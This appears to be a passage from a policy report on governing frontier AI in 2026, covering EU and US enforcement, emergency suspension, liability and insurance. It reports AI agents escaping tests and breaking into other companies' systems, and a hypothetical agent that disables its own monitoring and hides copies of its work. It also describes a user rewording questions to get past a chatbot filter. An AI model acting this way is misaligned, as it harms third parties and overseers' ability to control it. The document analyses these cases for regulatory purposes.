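Accounts differ on the date of the first information requests, mostly because some give the day they were sent and others the day they were announced. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, so he is well placed to know. Euractiv reported two days later that the Commission had used its powers that week. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) gives 1 September, the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

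According to Euractiv, the AI Office sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, covering protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Many reports say that the office wrote to more than 30 companies, which makes it sound as if all of them had to explain their safety practices.

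It was also unclear at first whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already talking closely with some of them. Cornelißen noted in September that officials had not said whether either company had received a formal request. In October, Inside IT reported that Virkkunen had named both companies, along with several Chinese firms that were not identified. The topics she listed match the August safety questions, so the two companies may well have been in the first group, though the request to them may have come later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to them after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

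In November the Commission followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

After nearly four months of enforcement, the only formal steps the Commission was known to have taken were questions. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, but that agency is separate from the AI Office, which has the power to compel an evaluation. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the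 computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to use all its powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

The Commission has some reason to be careful. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Nobody has to settle this as long as the companies answer the Commission's letters. A withdrawal order would probably bring the question before a court, and if the Commission lost, it would have much less influence over the next developer. But more letters won't resolve the doubt, and formally evaluating a model already on the EU market would be a fairly safe next step.

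### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry that began over the summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

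A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as how closely a company monitors its models. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can seek a court order to stop either, though most of its cases end in a settlement that requires the company to make changes. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete algorithms it had built with users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

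This lets the FTC order corrections without any new AI law. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. But the FTC's tests concern consumers. It is hard to accuse a company of deception if it made no promises about safety, and the victim of a rogue agent may never have been the company's customer. The agency also has to build a case after the event, which usually takes many months.

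### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would allow much faster action. Under the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover training and internal use as well as release.

The order could ban only one use, exclude only one group of customers, or apply only until the developer adds a certain safeguard. It would have to name the models, describe what creates the danger, and state what would end the suspension.

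The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the risk could be present today even if the disaster were years away. A court might require real urgency because of the word "imminent", but the drafters could easily make that requirement explicit.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. If everyone then used all the time allowed, the case would go as follows:

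- **Day 0:** the provisional order takes effect.
- **Day 10:** the developer asks for a hearing.
- **Day 40:** the Secretary decides the case.
- **Day 45:** the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final one.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding from current facts for each renewal. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed. If a developer says the risk has passed, the Secretary must respond within 14 days.

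At the hearing, the government has to share all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The burden of proof rightly falls on the government, but the standard is vague and the person who decides may be an official the Secretary has chosen. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer can't go to court until the order is final, so a mistaken order could stop a product for about six weeks before a judge looked at it. A judge could review the evidence within a few days while the order stayed in force, which answers the usual argument for delaying review, that a court case could take longer than the emergency.

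Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could also face up to ten years in prison, which should deter executives who might treat a fine as a business expense.

The bill is much weaker on problems that are serious but not urgent. If officials learned that a developer's monitoring was poor, they could use the emergency power to order a fix only if they also found an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, they would have to rely on fines for broken duties or on whatever corrections later regulations allowed. An ordinary corrective order, with a named fault, a deadline and a right to a hearing, would let them act early and with less disruption. Without one, officials may be tempted to stretch the emergency power or to wait until there is an emergency.

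### Stopping a model that only its developer uses

If a developer's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July, the FRONTIER Act's power would apply even if the model were a research version. The July attack was far from a catastrophe, but the Secretary would need to find only a risk of one. Agents that could attack one company might attack a power grid next, and the dispute would be over how likely that was.

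A partial order would often be better than a complete stop. The Secretary could ban the model from any computer with an internet connection but let investigators run it in a sealed environment to find out what went wrong. The order would also apply to modified versions, and to new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs after the developer receives the order. It would cover a successor trained earlier only if the Secretary named that model.

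It is hard to check whether a developer has complied with an order to suspend a model it uses only internally, because outsiders can't see whether the model is still running in the developer's data centre. The EU's power to order a model's withdrawal from the market is even less suited to such models, because they were never on the market.

### Switching off a service that people depend on

The US export control directive of June 2026 was a test of emergency suspension. After receiving it, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after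 a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. The disruption in June was probably smaller than a suspension could cause, because both models were new and Anthropic's older ones kept working. Losing a model would be much worse for a hospital that had spent two years building its records system around it. An order could reduce such harm by blocking only the dangerous function, or by giving customers a few days to move to an older model when the danger allows.

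The FRONTIER Act would have improved the procedure by requiring the Secretary to tell Anthropic what the danger was and how to end the suspension. But the June restrictions lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before a court could review a provisional order.

The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would not rule out another order like the June directive, which cited national security. A future administration could give the same reason and avoid the word "catastrophic". Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any emergency order against a frontier model, whatever the stated reason.

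### Recalling a model that anyone can download

Suspension is least effective when a developer has already published the weights. An order could make the developer take down its own copies and stop releasing updates. It would also bind people who know of the order and act together with the developer. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the files, and the bill gives the Secretary no way to order that person to delete them.

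Officials could slow the spread by acting against the companies that host the model, since most people don't have the hardware to run a large one. The emergency power is aimed at developers, so it wouldn't cover an independent hosting company unless that company was working with the developer. Other laws might reach domestic hosting companies, but copies would remain available in countries that don't cooperate. Similarly, an EU recall can remove a model from the main European platforms and products, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it.

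Drawing attention to a dangerous model may lead more people to download it before it disappears, so officials have to make the important decision about open weights before publication. A narrow licence could apply only to developers that want to publish the weights of a model more capable than any already available for download, and require them to test it first with its safeguards removed. It would not apply to hosted services or ordinary open models, which answers much of the complaint about delay. Its effectiveness would still depend on tests that can miss a danger and on other countries adopting a similar rule.

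## Fines, liability and insurance

A suspension can prevent further harm, but it doesn't compensate people a model has already harmed. A company pays a fine to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Liability is a duty to compensate victims, and a company can be liable even if it broke no AI law. With insurance, the company pays regular premiums and the insurer compensates victims up to an agreed limit. Insurance usually covers liability but not fines.

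### How heavily fines weigh on small and large developers

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

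New York's legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but later cut them. Kodama and Chen quote SB 53's penalty clause, which covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

Assuming one euro equals one dollar, the maximum EU fine is $18 million for a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $1.8 billion for one with $60 billion, or 3% of revenue in each case. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.17% of the smaller company's annual revenue and 0.0017% of the larger one's, or about nine minutes of the larger company's revenue.

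If the larger company released a model a week early by skipping a promised test, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, it would gain about $11.5 million. The fine would deter it only if a court counted many separate violations, or if the company cared more about the publicity than the money. The EU's formula avoids this problem but can be harsh on small firms. The maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with turnover of €30 million could be fined half that amount. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand that much for a minor breach.

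### Three liability rules, one injured patient

Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent to find out why a clinic hasn't paid a bill. The agent guesses a password, enters the clinic's network and accidentally alters some medical records. A nurse follows an altered record and gives a patient ten times the correct insulin dose. The patient suffers lasting injuries and sues the agent's developer for $2 million.

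Under negligence law, the patient has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The patient might show that the developer knew its agents sometimes guessed passwords and didn't add a cheap safeguard to stop them. The developer might reply that nobody could have foreseen how an unpaid bill would lead to an insulin overdose. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that excusing developers because the path to harm was new or obscure puts responsibility in the wrong place. Courts often require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and after the break-ins of 2026 a developer can hardly call an agent's intrusion into a computer unforeseeable.

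Under strict liability, a person injured by an AI agent has to prove that the agent caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to keeping wild animals. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief, compares a careless developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison describes negligence, because under strict liability the owner would usually be liable even if the cage was securely locked.

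Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. The patient could argue that the agent was unsafely designed because it could try passwords nobody had given it, or that the developer failed to warn customers. The law firm Shumaker expects both kinds of claim against AI vendors. In many American states, the patient would also have to show that a safer design was practical, which makes a design claim resemble negligence. Under European law, a product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

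The accounting firm could also be liable if it supervised the agent badly. If the developer had used the agent only internally, product liability would probably not apply, because the developer would not have sold or supplied anything. The patient could still sue for negligence.

### What the law provides now

The EU's revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

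The patient would have a good claim under the directive, but the clinic would have none, because only individuals can claim. They can do so for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI after the July attack.

A separate 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims in negligence cases. Once a victim had shown a relevant breach of duty, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an AI system therefore still depend on national laws, which vary by country.

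In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have long disagreed over whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the case. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by late September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

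Several bills would settle parts of that question. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). However, one of its tests is whether the developer used reasonable care, as quoted in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (Reason, 2025), which argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill's contents on congress.wiki also include liability for deployers and a federal right to sue. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The injured patient is such a third party because she never used the agent.

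AI companies may want Congress to reduce their liability. According to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it.

### Does hacking law reach developers?

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a confession. Most of the legal argument is about whether an AI agent's actions should be treated like an employee's.

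Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge under the current statute. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into anything. More broadly, according to Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge or intent. Such protection would reward developers for understanding their models poorly.

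Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, make the opposite case in *AI Gone Rogue*. They point to a clause that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards and gives it hacking tasks on a machine with some connection to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the clause doesn't solve the main problem.

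Their precedents have a similar weakness, because both involve deliberate acts, whereas OpenAI didn't choose to enter Hugging Face's servers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. The program spread across the internet and disabled computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a driver sue over a remote software update that Porsche had chosen to send and that had damaged his car's system.

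Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know what its agents might do. This is a strong argument that later incidents are reckless, but weaker proof of intent, since a company can know that something might happen and still try to prevent it.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity raises the question of who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent is used. In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity from using its shopping assistant on Amazon's site, according to a commentary by Zefang Wu. A later decision described by Ropes & Gray (2026) held that, on the facts presented, the user, not the AI tool, was accessing the site. The law firm thinks the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers. OpenAI's tests had no outside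 customer who could count as the user, so the decision probably gives OpenAI little help.

Officials have shown little interest in prosecuting developers. President Trump's June executive order told prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it didn't change what they have to prove. In September FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone connected with AI who breaks criminal law.

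Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Every frontier model can hack to some degree, so most cases would be about whether the precautions were reasonable. "Should have known" is close to ordinary negligence, an unusually low standard for a crime that could send executives to prison. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

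Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, proposes recklessness as a better standard. He wants prosecutors to test the existing law and Congress to extend it to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access. That would cover a company that ignored clear warnings, but not one whose agent got past its own careful defences.

### Harm larger than a company's assets

Even a clear liability rule gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss to society is $100 million:

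0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The precaution is therefore worth buying. But if the developer has only $2 billion in assets, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected payment is much smaller:

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

A developer with $2 billion in assets that cares only about money won't spend $50 million to eliminate a 1% chance of causing more than $5 billion in harm, because its expected payment is only $20 million. It would need at least $5 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Neither strict liability nor negligence solves it. The developer is clearly negligent under Learned Hand's test, since the precaution costs less than the expected harm, but a court still can't collect more than the developer has.

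The largest AI companies could pay for a $10 billion accident, but not for a severe pandemic. A smaller laboratory with a capable model and few assets has less to lose and therefore less reason to be careful.

### Gabriel Weil's proposals

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. In negligence cases, courts tend to examine whether a developer failed to take a specific precaution, such as adding a filter, and rarely ask whether it should have trained the model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider that question too, because it pays for the harm even if it wasn't negligent.

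Weil has since helped design bills in New York and Rhode Island, which he describes in a LawAI op-ed written with New Jersey legislator Andrew Macurdy. The bills would apply when an AI system does something that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person did it. If no user or intermediary intended the conduct or acted carelessly, the developer would pay, even if it had been careful. This resembles the rule that an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work. In the insulin case, the patient would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless. Macurdy's own bill, A5090, would let New Jersey's attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's system engages in criminal conduct.

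The main economic objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only some of the benefits. A model that helps find a cure for a disease earns its developer only a subscription fee. Companies might therefore hold back useful models. This is a good argument against strict liability for every chatbot error, but a weaker one when a model breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

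Weil's other main proposal is to use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. He would also allow them when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe.

For example, suppose a careless practice creates a 10% chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion. A court could instead charge for that risk when the smaller accident happens:

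$100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

The developer would pay $1.05 billion after the accident, which a company with $2 billion could afford. Its expected payment for both risks would rise from about $5 million to about $105 million, so it would have good reason to change the practice before either event occurred.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to such an award. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and the award in this example is 20 times. The court has also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Punishing it for a catastrophe that hasn't happened would be even harder to justify.

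Estimating the risk is also difficult. *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, a paper published by LawAI, argues that strict liability has an advantage over regulation because damages depend on the harm that occurs, so nobody has to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. This is true of ordinary compensation, but to set Weil's punitive damages, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If it put the chance at 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the award would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

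### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance could give the developer in the earlier example a reason to pay for the precaution. An insurer that promised to cover the full $10 billion would have to charge a premium of at least $100 million for a 1% risk. If the insurer dropped that premium once the developer had removed the risk, the developer would avoid a $100 million charge by spending $50 million. But the insurer has to be able to check that the developer has taken the precaution, because a developer has little reason to be careful if everyone is charged the same.

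The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An operator buys $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

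A pool would be harder to set up for AI. The nuclear industry has more than 90 similar reactors, while the FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably cover about five developers. Each would have to promise $2 billion for the pool to reach $10 billion. They would also have to let rivals or a shared insurer inspect their work closely, as nuclear operators do.

Insurance also can't cover the largest catastrophes. American property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion in capital, and they need it for hurricanes and car crashes too. The Price-Anderson Act deals with this problem for nuclear accidents by capping the industry's liability. Above the cap, Congress promises only to decide what to do, so victims or taxpayers bear the extra risk and the nuclear industry receives a hidden subsidy.

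Japan's nuclear operators had unlimited strict liability and had to arrange cover of ¥120 billion per site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster came to more than ¥10 trillion, over 80 times the required cover, and the government had to rescue the operator even with unlimited liability in place. A legislature could require AI developers to carry as much insurance as the market can supply, but it would still need other tools to prevent disasters that cost more than that.

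### When victims can't prove what happened

A victim has to connect the harm to a particular model, and may not know that an AI system was involved. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems, two of them had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Those two organisations could not have sued if Anthropic had not disclosed it. A duty to keep logs and notify victims would therefore make any liability rule more useful.

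Harm from misuse is harder to trace to a developer. Someone who makes a biological weapon might use two chatbots, a textbook and advice from a friend. The victims would have to show that one developer's model made a real difference, and the novice trial in Massachusetts shows how hard that is to measure even in a controlled experiment. The bills Weil helped design make the developer strictly liable only if no user intended the harm. A terrorist intends it and usually can't pay, so victims seeking compensation from the developer would still have to prove negligence.

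Open-weight models make both problems worse, because the developer has no logs of their use and can blame whoever removed the safeguards. An insurer would also have to set a premium for years of unknown future uses. Strict liability for all open-weight models might end open releases by small developers, while a group that published a model anonymously or from abroad would never pay. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that product, so victims can still sue it.

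### What insurers cover and exclude

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover losses it causes. Insurers have begun to clarify this, often by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for company directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

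Specialist AI insurance is also growing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool, such as a customer service chatbot, performs worse than it should. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and offers up to about $50 million of cover. These policies suit a business whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong price, but they are far too small for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

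Insurers worry most that one fault could affect thousands of customers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. The newspaper had reported a month earlier that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for only 3% of a $10 billion accident.

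## Matching the tools to the risks and combining them

Insurance can't cover the worst AI disasters, so governments have to combine compensation with tools that apply before harm occurs. There is little direct evidence about which combination works best, and most of the available evidence is expert opinion.

### How experts rate the tools

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts to rate 27 measures, before any American state had a frontier AI law. The 76 who completed the survey judged whether each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, biological and similar threats to public health, and harmful bias.

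Reporting incidents and sharing security information rated highest, with 70% to 91% of the experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. Agreement was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. The "audits" here are closer to outside evaluations, since the auditor tests the model. Customer checks and safety cases rated relatively low, and 9% and 7% of the experts, respectively, thought they were not yet feasible.

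These are opinions, not measured effects. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Those assumptions exclude most of the ways regulation fails. For example, Gujarat's old pollution audits would have seemed excellent under them. Only 8% of the respondents worked in industry, so the survey may also understate practical difficulties.

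A larger and newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), rates risks instead of tools. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. On average, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of doing so without new safeguards. With "pragmatic mitigations", five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. The experts evidently expect safeguards to help but not to be enough, though their answers don't show which safeguards matter most. The survey's definition of catastrophe also covered outcomes as different as a million deaths and $100 billion in losses.

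Experts can be badly wrong when they predict effects that are later measured. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who know the work best, predicted 40%.

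The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the most useful survey for choosing tools, but it covers only the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. Safeguards would bring it back down to 0.4% if developers kept their weights private and blocked jailbreaks, and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. On these figures, the combined measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, and the screening requirement would apply to DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

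### A novice with a paid account

Suppose a man with no training in biology subscribes to a chatbot and asks how to make a dangerous virus. A filter screens his question first. If he rewords his questions to get past the filter, monitoring may still connect them, and a reviewer can close his account. The developer will probably have these protections only if it tested the model for this ability and acted on the result.

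He can avoid the earlier safeguards by going elsewhere. He can take his remaining questions to another company, and SB 53 doesn't require the first company to report him, because nobody was hurt. He can also download a model with no filter. He still has to obtain DNA, so screening DNA orders may be the last barrier.

Suppose the filter stops 90% of such people, monitoring stops half of the rest, and DNA screening stops 80% of those who remain. If the barriers fail independently, 1% get through:

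0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

But if an equally capable model is available for download, the filter and the monitoring no longer apply, and 20% get through. A second filter on the paid service would not change that figure, so regulators gain more from barriers that fail for different reasons.

### A government that steals a model's weights

If a foreign intelligence agency bribes an engineer to copy a model's weights, the developer's own security has to be the first defense, because no official could respond before the engineer leaves with the drive. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code clearly requires developers to have security strong enough to stop a state agency.

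An incident report should come next. The EU code calls for one within days, as the FRONTIER Act would, but California requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. With a report, officials could warn other developers and trace how the thief got in. But skilled spies try to avoid detection, and a developer can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

Once a model has been stolen, no order or recall can retrieve the copy. Export controls still help if the thief is short of chips, because they limit how many copies it can run and how much further training it can do. But they don't stop a small hacking unit from running the model on a server or two. Preventing theft therefore deserves most of the effort, including help from intelligence agencies that know which companies spies are targeting.

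### A model that misbehaves inside the company

An AI agent that a developer uses for research switches off part of its monitoring and hides copies of its work. Nobody outside the company is affected, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had a victim who noticed it.

The developer's remaining monitoring is the first safeguard. If it raises an alert, staff can stop the agent. Otherwise, an employee or an auditor with inside access has to discover the deception. Even then, SB 53 may not require a report, because the developer judges whether the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require a report and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model if the danger were great enough.

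These outside tools all depend on someone inside the company noticing the problem and passing it on. Noticing is the weakest step, and a duty to monitor internal models would fix it. Protecting every employee who reports a problem, not only safety staff, would give officials a second way to hear about it.

### A danger found after anyone can download the model

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that incident reporting leaves a gap for open-weight models, because developers can't see what people do with their copies. Outsiders therefore have to act first. For example, a year after a company publishes a model's weights, researchers might find that a little extra training lets the model break into hospital equipment.

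Taking the model down stops only people who don't already have the files. From this point, the useful work is outside AI regulation. Manufacturers repair the equipment, and hospitals disconnect whatever can't be repaired. The researchers need a private way to warn the manufacturers and hospitals, since a public announcement would also inform attackers.

Only a test before publication, with that kind of extra training included, could have prevented this.

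### The tools against the four classes of risk

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence for each tool. They assume that the developer keeps control of the weights and that officials enforce the rules.

| Tool | Misuse | Loss of control | Weight theft | Wider social harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Some | Some | Little | Little |
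| Testing and safety cases | Good | Some | None | Little |
| Independent audits | Some | Good | Some | Little |
| Incident reports and investigations | Some | Good | Some | Little |
| Whistleblower protection | Some | Good | Some | Some |
| Controls on computing power | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Weight security | Some | Some | Good | None |
| Filters, user checks and monitoring | Good | Little | None | Some |
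| Labels | None | None | None | Some |
| Licences | Good | Some | Some | Little |
| Emergency suspension | Some | Good | None | Little |
| Fines, liability and insurance | Some | Some | Some | Some |

No tool works well against wider social harm, which often comes from many small acts that no single test or report would detect. For an open-weight model, most of the "Good" ratings would fall to "Little" once its weights are released.

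### What has to exist before a tool works

An official who wants to order a developer to fix a model needs evidence of a fault. That evidence might come from an audit, but an auditor needs a standard to judge the company against, and a standard for dangerous abilities needs a reliable way to test for them. A law that only gives officials the power to order fixes, or only requires audits, can therefore achieve very little even if it looks complete.

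Khan makes this criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She argues that it reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites:

- **Audits** need qualified auditors, and the framework would have the US testing centre, now called CAISSI, certify assessors and help build the field.
- **Evaluations for loss of control** need test methods that nobody has agreed on. The same is true of evaluations for AI that speeds up its own development.
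- **Incident reports** need a definition of a critical incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable one.
- **Liability and whistleblower protection** depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework doesn't define.

The framework's main safeguard is a compulsory government evaluation before release. But the evaluators couldn't block a model, and if they missed the deadline, the developer could release it without penalty. This would make the safeguard weakest when the evaluators were busiest. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission, which is sensible if the law limits the extension so that an understaffed office can't delay a model indefinitely.

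*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chips, arguing that governments should pay for research on unfinished monitoring technology instead of passing laws that assume it works. But waiting until every prerequisite is in place would also be a mistake, so a duty with a delayed start, like Illinois's audits, is a reasonable compromise. Transparency reports and whistleblower protection can start sooner. Khan considers them the easiest tools to set up because legislators can copy existing templates.
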